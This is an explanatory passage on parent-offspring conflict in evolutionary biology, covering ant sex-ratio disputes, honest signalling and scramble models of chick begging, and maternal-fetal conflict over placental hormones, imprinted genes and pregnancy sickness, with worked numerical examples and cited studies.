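The range between the parent's best outcome and the offspring's is called the battleground. In the example with full siblings, it runs from 3 to 3.5. The outcome that evolves within this range is called the resolution. In *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, Godfray (1995) reported widespread dissatisfaction with how few testable predictions the theory had given. He saw more hope in newer models that tried to predict the resolution.

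A biologist can calculate the battleground from relatedness and from the costs and benefits of food, but these costs and benefits are hard to measure and strongly affect the result. If extra food lost its value twice as fast, so that the benefit was 14x − 2x², the mother's best amount would still be 3, but the chick's would fall to 3.25. Small errors can also make agreement look like conflict. A biologist who finds that chicks get 3.2 units might think the chicks have partly won, but if the true cost per unit is 1.6 instead of 2, then 3.2 is exactly the mother's best amount.

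Predicting who gets their way requires all of this and more. Who controls the food matters most directly. A chick should get about 3 units if it can eat only what its mother feeds it and she can judge its condition, but about 3.5 if it can help itself to the food.

A mother who controls the food may still do best to let her chicks decide how much they get, if they know something she doesn't. Suppose half the chicks are hungry and half are well fed, and x units of food give them benefits of 10x − x² and 6x − x² respectively. Her best amounts are 4 units for a hungry chick and 2 for a well-fed one. If she can't tell them apart and gives each 3, she loses 1 per chick compared with the best she could do. If she lets each chick take its own best amount, they take 4.5 and 2.5, and she loses only 0.25 per chick. Kuijper and Johnstone (2018) point out that the conflict affects the exchange of information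 as well as food, which is why researchers use models of begging to study whether a chick's demands are honest.

Begging uses energy and may attract predators, which also limits what offspring can get. In the original example, if each unit beyond 3 adds 0.6 in effort or risk for the chick, it should stop at 3.2. If each extra unit adds 1 or more, it should stop at 3.

Most families also have more than two members with different interests. Parker, Royle and Hartley (2002) argue in *Intrafamilial conflict and parental investment* that the care we see in nature results from how all the conflicts in a family are resolved together, and that it depends partly on the mating system and on limits to reproduction. A model of a mother and one chick may therefore describe their conflict correctly and still predict the wrong amount of food.

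### Who controls the sex ratio in an ant colony?

Ant colonies are a good place to study disputed control because the queen and her workers favour different sex ratios, and biologists can measure the ratio a colony produces. The queen lays most of the eggs, using sperm she stored early in life. Most of her daughters become workers, who raise the brood. The colony also produces young queens and males, which usually have wings and leave to mate.

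Trivers and Hare combined Fisher's argument with the unusual relatedness of haplodiploid siblings. If the queen has mated with one male, a worker is related by 3/4 to her sisters and by 1/4 to her brothers, while the queen is related by 1/2 to both her daughters and her sons. If all colonies invest equally in young queens and males, Fisher's argument implies that a queen gains nothing by changing her colony's investment, but her workers gain three times as much from feeding a sister as from feeding a brother.

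If workers everywhere favour their sisters, males become scarcer and each can expect more mates. When colonies invest three times as much in females as in males, food spent on males produces three times as many descendants as the same amount spent on females. This exactly offsets the workers' closer relatedness to their sisters. The queen and workers therefore disagree over the range between 50 per cent investment in females, which is best for the queen, and 75 per cent, which is best for the workers.

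The queen and her workers disagree less if she mates more than once. With two equally successful mates, the workers' average relatedness to their sisters falls to 1/2, and they should favour investing twice as much in sisters as in brothers. If one of the queen's daughters replaces her, the remaining workers are equally related to the new queen's sons and daughters, so they should favour equal investment, as she does.

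The queen controls whether she fertilises an egg, but the workers feed the larvae and can kill them. In many species, workers can also lay unfertilised eggs, which become males. Trivers and Hare argued that a queen should usually win a dispute over who lays these eggs, because she can eat the workers' eggs or attack the workers that lay them. She loses little by killing one worker, whereas a worker who killed her would destroy the colony's only source of young queens and new workers. But the workers feed the brood many thousands of times, and no queen can supervise every feeding. Trivers and Hare suggested the principle that "to those who do the work shall be delegated the authority" over how it is allocated, though they also found an exception.

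### The evidence for three to one

To test the theory, Trivers and Hare gathered counts of young queens and males, mostly from nests that researchers had dug up. They multiplied the number of each sex by its average dry weight to roughly estimate the resources the colony had put into it. They did the same for insects in which workers should have less influence or none.

| Insects | Expected investment in females for each unit in males | Observed average or range |
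|---|---|---|
| 21 ant species with one queen per colony | About 3 if workers have control | 3.45 |
| 2 slave-making ants | 1 | 1.00 |
| Bumblebees (5 species) | Between 1 and 3 | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| Termites (9 species) | 1 | 1.62 |
| Solitary bees and wasps, natural nests | 1 | 1.07 |

Slave-making ants are an exception to the rule about work and authority, and they provide the most revealing comparison. Their workers raid the nests of other species and carry off young, which grow up to work in the raiders' nest. These captives raise the slave-maker queen's brood but are not related to it, so they gain nothing by favouring females. One slave-making species, *Leptothorax duloticus*, takes most of its captives from *Leptothorax curvispinosus*. In their own nests, *curvispinosus* workers raise about three times as much female as male by weight, but in the slave-makers' nests the ratio is close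 to one to one, as expected if the bias in ordinary colonies serves the workers' interests. However, the comparison includes only two slave-making species, and they are close relatives.

A parasitic bumblebee fitted the prediction less well. Its queen takes over another species' nest and gets considerable help from the host's workers, so she should also be able to invest equally in sons and daughters. But the investment ratio was about two to one in favour of females. Trivers and Hare noted that these females had been weighed before hibernation, when they are heavier than the spring females used for most of the other bumblebees.

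In 1977, Alexander and Paul Sherman argued that the ant data were too variable and the measures too uncertain to establish a ratio of three to one, and that local mate competition could explain the excess of females without worker control. Their first argument has merit, because the ratios for single-queen ants ranged from 1.6 to 8.9, and worker control does not explain values far above 3. Dry weight also exaggerates the energy needed to raise females. In the one ant for which Trivers and Hare had detailed energy measurements, females required about three quarters of the energy their weight suggested. The same correction would reduce the average for all 21 species from 3.45 to about 2.6, which is still well above the queen's preferred ratio.

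Local mate competition could produce a bias of the right size. Under the formula for wasps, mothers should produce 79 per cent daughters if two share a patch and 70 per cent if three do, and the workers' 75 per cent falls between these values. But a bias this large requires intense competition between brothers. The fire ant *Solenopsis invicta*, the best studied of Trivers and Hare's species, normally mates with unrelated partners and still had a ratio of 3.54.

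Even differences in sex ratio between colonies do not prove that workers control the ratio. Small ant colonies often produce mostly males, and large ones mostly females. *Variable sex ratio among colonies of ants* (Frank, 1987) showed that local mate competition could explain this pattern, even if the competing males are only slightly related and the population's overall sex ratio hardly changes.

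Comparing species has further problems. Chapuisat and Keller (1999), in *Testing kin selection with sex allocation data in eusocial hymenoptera*, warn that closely related species may not count as independent evidence. Species also differ in ways other than relatedness. Those with several related queens per colony tend to invest more in males, as worker control predicts, but their young queens often stay at home and compete for resources, which also favours males. *Between-year variation in population sex ratio* (2011) compared 47 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that a species' sex ratio can also vary between years for no known reason.

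### Tests within a single species

A better test compares colonies of the same species that differ in how closely the workers are related to the brood. Jacobus Boomsma and Alan Grafen worked out in the early 1990s what workers should do in such a population. Suppose 70 per cent of colonies have a queen who mated once and 30 per cent have a queen who mated twice. If the first group raises only females and the second only males, the population invests 2.33 times as much in females, so food spent on a male produces 2.33 times as many descendants as food spent on a female. Workers in the first group are three times as closely related to sisters as to brothers, so they still do better by raising sisters. Workers in the second group are only twice as closely related to sisters as to brothers, so they do better by raising brothers.

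Colonies should therefore specialise in one sex, even though the workers' relatedness differs only moderately between colonies. This prediction is much more specific than an average of three to one. It also distinguishes the workers' interests from the queen's, because a queen is equally related to her sons and daughters however many males she has mated with.

*Sex-ratio bias, relatedness asymmetry and queen mating frequency in ants* (Sundström 1994) found this pattern in a Finnish population of *Formica truncorum*. Each colony had one queen, and the sex ratios fell into two groups, with a significantly higher proportion of males in colonies whose queen had mated more than once. The correlation alone doesn't show who caused the difference, since the queens could have laid different proportions of male eggs.

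Sundström, Chapuisat and Keller (1996), in *Conditional manipulation of sex ratios by ant workers*, dealt with this problem in another Finnish wood ant, *Formica exsecta*. They reported that workers eliminated males and raised more young queens in colonies whose queen had mated once, but not in colonies whose queen had mated several times. This is strong evidence for worker control in this population, because it shows both what the workers do and when they do it.

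Killing brothers wastes the food the colony has already given them, but workers can also change the sex ratio by influencing whether female larvae become queens or more workers. *Ant workers selfishly bias sex ratios by manipulating female development* (Hammond, Bruford and Bourke, 2002) describes this method in *Leptothorax acervorum*. In the population studied, workers in colonies with one queen, who were relatively closely related to their sisters, raised mainly young queens, while workers in colonies with several queens raised mainly males.

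### How often do workers get their way?

By 2008, researchers had found that sex ratios differed in the predicted way in 19 of 25 species or populations. Meunier, West and Chapuisat (2008), in *Split sex ratios in the social Hymenoptera*, measured the strength of the effect by combining data from the seven species with suitable records of queen replacement or the number of mates. Differences in relatedness explained 21 per cent of the variation in sex ratio between colonies, compared with an average of 3.6 per cent for effects in studies of ecology and evolution. With so few species, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 4 to 45 per cent.

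The results varied greatly. The correlation was 0.75 in *Formica truncorum* but close to zero across 64 colonies of the black garden ant, *Lasius niger*. One possible reason is that workers can't easily tell how many mates their mother had, because she mated before they were born. They would have to judge from how much their nestmates differ genetically. It should be easier for workers to detect when a queen has been replaced, and the average correlation was higher in the three bee species where this happened (0.55) than in the four species where the number of mates varied (0.37). But with so few species, the difference could easily be due to chance.

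Queens can also limit what workers can do. Workers can kill males, but they can't turn an unfertilised egg into a female. If a queen lays few fertilised eggs, her workers have to raise males or produce fewer young. In 2001, Luc Passera and colleagues found evidence of this in the fire ant, which had seemed one of the best examples of worker control. When they swapped queens between colonies that specialised in different sexes, each colony's sex ratio changed to match that of its new queen's original colony.

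Some colonies may specialise in one sex for a reason that earlier tests had not considered. Lagunas-Robles, Purcell and Brelsford (2021), in *Linked supergenes underlie split sex ratio and social organization in an ant*, examined 34 colonies of *Formica glacialis* that produced young queens and 34 that produced males. The sex produced was closely associated with a supergene, a large stretch of chromosome whose genes are usually inherited together. One version was present in 31 of the queen-producing colonies, while in 27 of the male-producing colonies the workers and males tested had only the other version. This suggests that the sex a colony produces depends at least partly on which versions its queen carries.

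This does not account for the *Formica exsecta* result, since those workers removed males in the colonies where they stood to gain from it. But specialised colonies are not enough to show that workers have won. Researchers also need to compare the sex ratio of the eggs with that of the surviving brood, and check whether any change between the two depends on the workers' relatedness to the young they raise.

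## Is begging by young birds an honest signal or a contest?

A parent bird that returns with food finds several open mouths and usually fills one of them within seconds. It can't see directly how hungry each chick is. Biologists model begging in two ways, which differ in who decides where the food goes. In honest signalling models, the parent decides, and the chicks' begging reveals their need. Godfray published the most influential of these models in 1991. In scramble models, which Geoffrey Parker and colleagues developed, the chicks compete and the parent feeds whichever wins.

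### Two chicks and one caterpillar

Suppose a parent brings one caterpillar to two chicks that are full siblings. The caterpillar is worth 10 units of fitness to the hungry chick and 6 to the well-fed one. The parent can't tell which is which, so it feeds the chick that begs, and picks at random if both beg or neither does.

The caterpillar is worth 6 to the well-fed chick if it eats and 5 if its sibling does, because it counts its sibling's gain of 10 at half value. If both chicks beg, each gets the caterpillar half the time, so the well-fed chick gains an average of 0.5 by begging rather than staying quiet. The hungry chick compares 10 with half of 6, a difference of 7, so it gains an average of 3.5 by begging. If the energy or risk involved in begging takes away 1 unit, only the hungry chick benefits from begging, and the parent can rely on begging as a sign of hunger.

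A larger penalty for begging also keeps it honest, but the family may be worse off. If begging took 3 from the chick that begged, the hungry chick would still beg, and the family would gain 7 in all. The family would gain 8 on average if the parent ignored begging and chose a chick at random. When parents and chicks have no conflict over the food, chicks can communicate their need honestly without any penalty. If the caterpillar were worth only 4 to the well-fed chick, for example, that chick would do better to let its sibling eat, so it would stay quiet even if begging carried no penalty.

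In a scramble, the caterpillar goes to whichever chick reaches it first. The hungry chick has 7 units at stake and its sibling only 1, so the hungry chick should struggle harder and will often win. But if the well-fed chick is much bigger, it may win with little effort, and the family then gains 6 instead of 10.

The models also differ over how much food parents bring in total, as Rebecca Kilner and Camilla Hinde explain in a chapter of *The Evolution of Parental Care* (Royle, Smiseth and Kölliker, 2012). In scramble models, parents bring more than is best for them, because the chicks would otherwise waste too much effort competing, but less than is best for the chicks. In Godfray's model, parents can bring the amount that is best for them, or close to it.

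### Do parents choose?

The honest-signal and contest models both predict that hungry chicks will beg more and get more food, so the most common observation about begging doesn't distinguish them. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026), in *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, counted 33 studies of how hunger affects begging posture, 32 of which found that hungrier chicks begged more intensely. Lichtenstein and Dearborn (2004) noted that the models had generally not yielded predictions that would distinguish them. Their experiments showed that the chicks of two parasitic cowbirds, which grow up in other species' nests, also beg according to short-term need. These chicks are unrelated to the adults that feed them, so begging can reflect hunger even when a chick has no genetic reason to spare its foster parents.

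A more useful test is whether a parent will pass over a large or well-placed chick to feed a hungry one. *Size matters but hunger prevails* reports that blue tit parents fed the hungriest chick whatever its size, although the chicks also competed much as scramble models assume. Kilner's experiments showed that canary mothers choose carefully when some chicks are hungrier than others, but when the whole brood is very hungry, they let the chicks compete, then feed the winners. Kilner and Hinde therefore doubt that either parents or chicks have complete control, and they expect the balance to vary between families and with the food supply.

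Before a parent arrives, barn owl chicks partly settle which of them will get the next food item. They call to one another in the nest, and the hungriest chick deters the rest from competing, as *Avian hissing sounds*, a 2025 review, describes. Its full siblings gain by holding back if the item is worth at least twice as much to the hungriest chick as to them. The chicks control the outcome, as in a scramble, but they also signal their need honestly.

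### How much can a parent learn from begging?

In Godfray's model, each level of need produces its own level of begging, so a parent could read a chick's exact condition from its display. Redondo and Parejo-Pulido tested this by filming 24 wild broods of six-day-old spotless starlings and scoring 934 feedings. The longer a chick had gone without food, the sooner it begged and the further it stretched. But a chick's place in the begging order and its posture together reduced uncertainty about the time since its last meal by only about 4 per cent.

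They also took two chicks from each of 25 broods into the laboratory and recorded their begging 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. The chicks stretched up fully in 19, 36 and 48 per cent of displays. If the three waiting times are equally common, a parent who sees a full stretch and guesses that the chick has waited 90 minutes will be right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a blind guess. Chicks usually reached their highest posture at once and then sank back, so the lower postures mostly marked the end of a display rather than moderate hunger.

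Redondo and Parejo-Pulido think begging fits a pooling model better, in which chicks in several states behave alike and a parent can distinguish only the extremes. Begging could also work mainly by catching the parent's attention. Neither possibility makes it dishonest. These parents brought a single item on 94 per cent of visits, so they needed only to pick a suitable chick, and a rough signal may be enough for that. The time since a chick's last meal is an imperfect measure of its need, so begging might reveal somewhat more about need than these figures suggest.

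The parents' feeding choices fit both families of models. Parents favoured the chick that begged first, but they also favoured heavier chicks and those in good positions in the nest. A parent that takes the first beggar to be the hungriest will behave much like one that feeds whichever chick wins the contest.

### Is begging costly?

Early studies measured the oxygen begging chicks consumed and concluded that begging uses little energy. Later researchers looked for harm to growth and health, usually by making some chicks beg longer than others for the same amount of food. The results conflicted, sometimes within a single species. Canary chicks that had to beg harder gained weight more slowly. *Benefits of Extra Begging Fail to Compensate for Immunological Costs* reports an experiment on 24 southern shrike chicks from eight nests, in which extra food did not make up for the harm extra begging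 did to their immune response.

Parejo-Pulido, Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health*, suspected that the experimental method had caused some of these costs. In many experiments, researchers stimulated the long-begging chicks more often, which could have caused stress and weakened their immune systems. To avoid this, Parejo-Pulido's team kept 58 starling chicks in pairs of nestmates and played both members of a pair the same recorded feeding calls. One chick got its food as soon as it gaped, while the other had to keep begging. The chicks that had to keep begging did so for 34 seconds at a time, 3.7 times as long as the others. Per hour, they begged for 1.7 times as long as wild chicks. Both groups ate the same amount.

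After two days, the groups did not differ significantly in weight gain, stress hormone levels or any of 12 measures of immunity and oxidative stress (chemical damage to cells and the defences against it). This is the most careful of these experiments, but Parejo-Pulido and colleagues go too far in treating confidence intervals that include zero as evidence of no relevant effect, because such intervals may also include a modest harmful effect. Two days may also be too short. In *A Long-Term Experimental Study Demonstrates the Costs of Begging*, Soler, Ruiz-Raya and colleagues (2014) treated house sparrow chicks similarly for five days and found harmful effects that did not appear in the short term. However, earlier sparrow experiments had the problem of unequal stimulation.

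Even if chicks lost nothing by ordinary begging, this would not refute honest signalling. In the caterpillar example, the well-fed chick stays quiet because of what it would lose by begging, and the hungry chick need not lose anything. To test this, researchers would have to measure what a well-fed chick loses by exaggerating its hunger and compare that with what it gains. This is difficult because well-fed chicks don't beg voluntarily. These experiments also could not measure the risk from predators or the loss to siblings.

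Scramble models also need begging to reduce a chick's fitness, since rivals would otherwise have no reason to hold back. If begging has a negligible effect on fitness, it is hard to see why a scramble would produce the nearly universal link between hunger and begging. The link would then be easier to explain as signalling between relatives whose interests mostly agree. But the evidence isn't good enough to show that the effect is negligible.

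### Need or quality?

When food is short, the parent may no longer do best by feeding the hungriest chick. Suppose a meal would raise a weak chick's chance of survival from 5 to 15 per cent and a strong chick's from 60 to 75. The parent should feed the strong one. The weak chick still has reason to beg, because its own gain of 10 points is more than half of its sibling's 15. The parent should therefore ignore begging and look for signs of a chick's quality, meaning its long-term prospects. It might use body size, or the colour of the chick's mouth, which partly depends on pigments that a chick in poor condition may be unable to spare.

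Caro, Griffin and colleagues tested this idea in *Unpredictable environments lead to the evolution of parental neglect in birds* (2016), using 1,544 correlations from 306 studies of 143 species. They expected parents to respond to chicks' need in species that can usually raise the whole brood, and to chicks' quality in species where some chicks usually starve. Many species where chicks usually starve have an unpredictable food supply and lay more eggs than they can raise in an ordinary year.

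The results broadly matched the predictions. In species that usually raise the whole brood, chicks in worse condition begged more, but in species that often lose chicks, begging had no general relation to condition. Parents responded more to begging when conditions were good, and more to size and mouth colour when conditions were poor. They also preferred large chicks more strongly in species that often lose part of the brood.

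In 17 of 61 species, parents did not favour the chicks that begged most. This count probably exaggerates how much species differ, because Caro and colleagues estimated that only 23 per cent of the variation in the parents' response reflected real differences, and the rest was sampling error. Parents fed smaller chicks more in only 2 of 120 species. This counts against the view that parents simply look for the neediest chick, but it doesn't prove that they prefer quality, since large chicks may just push their way to the front. Hoopoes offer clearer evidence of a preference, because mothers sometimes force food into the beaks of large, silent chicks while smaller ones beg beside them, which would not happen if the chicks were simply competing for food.

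Parents of the same species also seem to respond differently to their chicks' signals depending on conditions. When researchers gave extra food to hihi, a New Zealand bird, the parents paid less attention to the colour of their chicks' mouths. Alpine swifts that breed early, when food is plentiful, favour chicks that reflect less ultraviolet light, while those that breed later, in worse conditions, favour chicks that reflect more. Caro and colleagues add that parents may respond less to begging in bad times simply because every chick is hungry and they all beg alike.

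### Does begging show conflict?

Kilner and Hinde argue that a visible fight, as noisy begging appears to be, is not evidence of evolutionary conflict. They require evidence of a battleground and evidence that changing the usual amount of investment benefits one side and harms the other. Research on turtle eggs meets this standard. In three species, selection on the young favoured larger eggs than selection on mothers did, so larger eggs would benefit the young at their mothers' expense. The eggs are close to the best size for the mothers, as we might expect when the young cannot influence egg size.

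The best-known experiments on begging and conflict used captive canaries. Hinde, Johnstone and Kilner (2010), in *Parent-Offspring Conflict and Coadaptation*, swapped young between nests, so that chicks grew up with parents whose generosity did not match what their own mother had prepared them for. Each of 21 pairs raised one brood of its own and one foreign brood. Foreign chicks that begged more than the foster mother's own chicks grew relatively slowly, because they used energy on begging that she did not reward.

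Normally chicks avoid this waste. According to the University of Cambridge's *Mother knows best even before birth* (2010), substances in the egg lead a chick to beg vigorously if its parents will be generous and to demand less if they won't. Nobody had identified these substances at the time, though hormones are likely candidates.

The experiment is good evidence that canary mothers control the food supply and that excessive begging harms chicks when they do. It is weaker evidence of conflict. Mothers and chicks both gain if chicks don't waste energy, so the match between begging and feeding could have evolved even if the same amount of food were best for both. Kilner said that the substances in the egg benefit the chick, because a mismatch directly penalises the chick but not the mother. Kilner and Hinde think mothers give their chicks close to the amount of food that is best for the mothers,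 but they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this.

Estramil, Eens and Müller (2013), in *Coadaptation of Offspring Begging and Parental Provisioning*, exchanged whole clutches of canary eggs and again found that begging and feeding were matched, but they detected no cost to the mothers' later reproduction. Thomson and Hadfield (2018), in *No evidence for sibling or parent–offspring coadaptation in a wild population*, studied more than 400 blue tit broods in which some chicks had been moved to another nest. Moved and unmoved chicks did not differ in weight or survival. Swapping only some of the chicks could miss a match between parents and a whole brood, so the canary result may still be sound, but it has not yet been shown to hold for birds in general.

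If chicks are in conflict with their parents, they should exaggerate more in species whose parents often separate or die between broods, because later young will then be only half siblings. Caro, West and Griffin, in *Sibling conflict and dishonest signaling in birds*, found this pattern across 60 species. Begging was also a less reliable guide to condition when chicks had more competition from nestmates and when their parents were likely to breed again. This comparison is closer to a test of conflict than the canary experiments are, because a chick that only signaled its need would have no reason to beg differently when its mother was likely to find a new mate.

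Bebbington and Kingma (2017), in *No evidence that kin selection increases the honesty of begging signals*, questioned whether relatedness to future siblings explained the pattern. They suggested, among other alternatives, that species with lasting pairs also differ in brood size, and so in how much nestmates compete. *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* replies that the original analysis had already allowed for brood size, and that the two factors overlapped too little to be confused. The reply deals with that alternative, but other differences between the species could still explain the pattern. The comparison also measured chicks' behaviour but not how many descendants they or their parents left, so it can't show that the chicks' exaggeration benefited them or harmed their parents.

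## Do pregnancy and weaning in mammals show conflict between mother and offspring?

A pregnant mammal feeds her young through her blood and can't restrict the supply as easily as a bird can choose which chick to feed. In 1993 the evolutionary biologist David Haig argued that the conflict Trivers had described should therefore begin in the womb, with selection favouring fetal genes that draw more from the mother than her own genes are selected to give. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (Furness, 2025) points out that Trivers had already suggested that conflict over birth weight might be more intense than conflict over nursing in the following weeks.

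### Arteries, sugar and insulin

Early in human pregnancy, cells from the fetal side of the placenta invade the lining of the womb and remodel its arteries into wide vessels that the mother can't constrict to reduce blood flow to the placenta. She also can't lower the nutrients in that blood without depriving her own tissues. The placenta can also release hormones directly into her bloodstream.

One of these hormones, human placental lactogen, makes the mother's tissues less responsive to insulin. Sugar then stays in her blood longer after a meal, and the fetus can take up more of it. The mother responds by producing more insulin, which brings her blood sugar back down. If she can't produce enough, she develops gestational diabetes. Haig thought an arms race between mother and fetus would explain why the placenta produces so much hormone with so little effect.

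A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the fetus does best when its mother's blood sugar is 10 units above the level that is best for her. Each loses the square of the gap between the actual level and its own best level, plus half the square of the amount by which its hormones shift the level. In the stable outcome, the placenta raises blood sugar by 12 units and the mother lowers it by 8, which leaves it 4 units above her best level. The fetus then loses 108 and the mother 48. If neither produced any hormone, the fetus would lose only 100 and the mother nothing, but this outcome is unstable because a fetus that produced a little hormone would lose less.

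Crespi (2024), in *Nausea, vomiting and conflict in pregnancy*, suggests that a distinctive sign of such a tug of war is that removing the hormone may have almost no effect, because both sides "drop the rope". The lack of an effect is weak evidence of conflict. In the model, removing only the placenta's hormone would leave blood sugar 8 units below the mother's best level unless she also stopped producing the extra insulin. Removing a hormone that did nothing important would also have no effect.

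### Would a fetus gain by staying longer?

Furness applies Haig's argument to the timing of birth. Among American babies born singly in 2022, the average weight was 3,272 grams, but newborn deaths were least common among those weighing between 3,500 and 3,700 grams. Pregnancies lasted 38.45 weeks on average, and deaths were least common at 39 to 40 weeks. We would expect gaps like these if babies gained from growing a little larger than was best for their mothers.

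The gap in weight is better evidence than the gap in time. Premature births pull down the average length of pregnancy, but the median, 39 weeks, was in the safest range. The median weight, 3,300 grams, was below the safest range for weight. But some small babies are small because they are ill, so these figures don't show that an average baby would be safer if it were heavier. They also leave out the added burden a heavier baby would place on its mother.

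Conflict over timing also requires both mother and offspring to have some influence on it, and there is good evidence that they do. Family studies attribute 11 to 35 per cent of the variation in the length of pregnancy to the fetus's genes and 13 to 23 per cent to the mother's. Women whose first baby came very early were a third less likely to have another very early birth if they had changed partners, which also suggests fetal influence, because a father's genes can affect the date only through the fetus.

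### Genes from fathers and genes from mothers

Some of the best evidence for Haig's view comes from imprinted genes, which are active or silent depending on which parent they came from. *Loss of imprinting of the Igf2-H19 ICR1 enhances placental endocrine capacity* reports 260 imprinted genes in mice and 228 in humans, with 63 in common.

The earlier chick food example shows why the parent of origin should matter. There, an offspring that received x units of food gained 8x − x², and its mother's later young lost 2x. Suppose those later young all have different fathers.

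- A gene that the offspring got from its mother has a 1/2 chance of being in each of the later young. It does best when 7x − x² is highest, at 3.5 units.
- A gene that the offspring got from its father is not in the later young at all, so it does best when 8x − x² is highest, at 4 units.

The best amount for the mother is 3 units. The 3.75 we calculated for an offspring with half siblings is the average of two conflicting best amounts within the offspring, 3.5 and 4, so the fetus is not a single chooser. *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig* describes Haig as treating an organism as something like a society whose members have competing interests.

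The theory predicts that active genes from fathers tend to increase growth and active genes from mothers tend to restrain it. In mice, the gene *Igf2* produces a powerful growth factor, and the father's copy is the one that matters for growth. *The imprinted Igf2-Igf2r axis is critical for matching placental microvasculature expansion* describes how deleting the father's copy leaves mice as stunted as those with no working copy, while mice without the mother's copy are normal.

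A second gene, *Igf2r*, has the opposite effect, and its active copy comes from the mother. *Imprinted Grb10, encoding growth factor receptor bound protein 10, regulates fetal growth* explains that *Igf2r* makes a receptor that inhibits growth by acting as a sink for the growth factor. Mice that lack the receptor grow too large. *The role and interaction of imprinted genes in human fetal growth* lists other genes that fit the pattern. Deleting *Mest* or *Peg3*, whose active copies come from the father, stunts growth, while deleting *H19* or *Grb10*, whose active copies come from the mother, causes overgrowth.

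This arrangement is hard to explain if the system evolved only to give the fetus the right amount of food. One active gene could set the growth rate without a second gene to remove its product, and efficiency doesn't explain why the active copy of the growth-promoting gene comes from the father and that of the growth-limiting gene from the mother. Still, Keverne (2001) lists several other explanations of imprinting, including defence against viral DNA and against embryos that develop without a father, and finds that no single theory explains it completely. These alternatives could explain why some genes are imprinted at all, but they don't obviously predict the opposite effects on growth.

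The mouse results also don't fully apply to humans. According to *Evolution of Placental Hormones*, the ancestors of primates lost the imprinting of *Igf2r*, so our lineage lacks the clearest pair of opposing genes. The evidence also concerns a conflict between two sets of genes inside the fetus. It supports the reasoning behind maternal–fetal conflict, but it doesn't show how much a mouse mother loses when her pups grow faster.

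### Is pregnancy sickness a sign of conflict?

About 70 per cent of pregnancies involve nausea or vomiting. In the most severe form, hyperemesis gravidarum, women can't eat or drink normally and often lose weight. *GDF15 linked to maternal risk of nausea and vomiting during pregnancy* (Fejzo, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) traced much of the risk to GDF15, a hormone that acts on the brainstem. Many tissues release it under stress, and the placenta produces it in very large amounts.

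People make two versions of the hormone GDF15, which differ in a single amino acid, so it is possible to trace where the GDF15 in a pregnant woman's blood comes from. In pregnancies where only the mother could have made one of the versions, that version was typically 0.6 per cent of the total, so nearly all the GDF15 came from the fetus and placenta. Levels were higher in 57 women in hospital with hyperemesis than in 56 women with little or no sickness, although the two groups overlapped considerably.

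How sick a woman becomes also depends on how much GDF15 she is used to. Carriers of one rare gene variant have less than half the usual level when they are not pregnant, and at least ten times the usual risk of hyperemesis. Women with beta-thalassaemia, a blood disorder, have high levels throughout life. Only about 5 per cent of them reported any nausea or vomiting in pregnancy, compared with more than 60 per cent of similar women without the disorder. Mice given one dose of the hormone responded much less to a second dose three days later.

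The fetus's own genes may matter too. Six women with the rare variant had 17 pregnancies between them. Hyperemesis occurred in all ten pregnancies in which the fetus lacked the variant, but in only four of the seven in which the fetus carried it. We would expect this if fetuses with the variant made less of the hormone. But if the fetus's genes made no difference, all three pregnancies without hyperemesis would still be ones in which the fetus carried the variant about 5 per cent of the time, so Fejzo and colleagues rightly treat the result as a reason to do a larger study.

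These findings show that a fetal hormone changes how a mother feels and eats. Conflict also requires that she would leave more descendants if the fetus made less of it. Fejzo and colleagues mention an older suggestion that nausea protects both mother and fetus from toxins and infections in food. If so, both may gain from the hormone.

Crespi argues that the fetus gains more from the hormone GDF15 than the mother does, so the best level is higher for the fetus. Women with ordinary pregnancy sickness have fewer miscarriages, GDF15 seems to help the placenta invade the womb, and higher levels are associated with higher blood sugar in the mother. Some evidence suggests that GDF15 also increases insulin production, which would be the mother's way of countering the higher blood sugar.

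The link with miscarriage is the weakest part of this case. Stadtmauer (2025), in *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness*, describes a study of 2,407 women in which those who vomited had 69 per cent lower odds of losing the pregnancy. But embryos that are already failing may produce less of the hormone and so cause less sickness, which could create this link even if sickness doesn't protect the pregnancy.

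Stadtmauer proposes treating the nausea of pregnancy as a by-product, as a starting assumption. The hormone GDF15 already caused nausea in response to toxins and illness long before the placenta made much of it. Placental production rose 100- to 1,000-fold more than 40 million years ago, in the ancestors of apes and Old World monkeys, and human mothers still feel the effects. No known change of diet accompanied the rise, which counts against the idea that the nausea evolved to protect the fetus from dangerous food. The placenta did change at about that time, so the hormone may have had some other function there. Conflict is still possible, because a hormone that helped the placenta grow could also have caused it to take more from the mother than was best for her.

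Women with hyperemesis miscarry more than twice as often as others, so it harms the fetus as well as the mother. Conflict would be easier to detect in the ordinary range of sickness, where gene variants could help separate the mother's influence from the fetus's. Some variants that raise GDF15 make sickness worse when the fetus carries them and milder when the mother does. If there is conflict, these variants should improve a baby's survival when the fetus carries them, and its mother should have fewer children afterwards. Crespi predicts that drugs that lower GDF15 will harm fetuses in pregnancies that would not have led to hyperemesis. The food-protection hypothesis also predicts some harm, so a trial would have to follow the mothers as well to distinguish the two.

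### Shared interests and failures

The same difficulty affects most of Haig's examples. A mother loses a great deal if her fetus dies, so she benefits, up to a point, from wide arteries and extra sugar in her blood. A placental hormone may simply signal to her body that a healthy fetus is present and needs food.

Chorionic gonadotropin, the hormone that pregnancy tests detect, could both inform the mother about her embryo and reflect a conflict between them. An embryo has to produce it to keep the pregnancy going. *Selfish evolution of placental hormones* describes Haig's proposal that this began as a test of the embryo's quality. If mothers gain by ending unpromising pregnancies early, selection should make them respond only to a stronger signal. Embryos should then evolve ways to send a stronger signal using few resources, such as a version of the hormone that lasts longer in the blood.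 The human hormone does last longer than its ancestral form, but that change would also make a signal that accurately reflects quality more efficient.

Complications of pregnancy are even harder to interpret. In pre-eclampsia, a pregnant woman develops dangerously high blood pressure. *Pre-eclampsia and maternal–fetal conflict* suggests that genes for deeper placental invasion, which benefit the fetus, persist alongside maternal genes that suppress the invasion, and that some combinations of the two cause disease. This could explain why the disorder is common only in humans, whose placentas are the most invasive of any mammal's. But a demanding organ can also fail without any conflict, as hearts do, even though every cell in the body benefits from a working heart. The existence of a disorder is therefore poor evidence of conflict. It would be much better to show that particular fetal and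 maternal genes have opposite effects on the disorder.

### What a tantrum can mean

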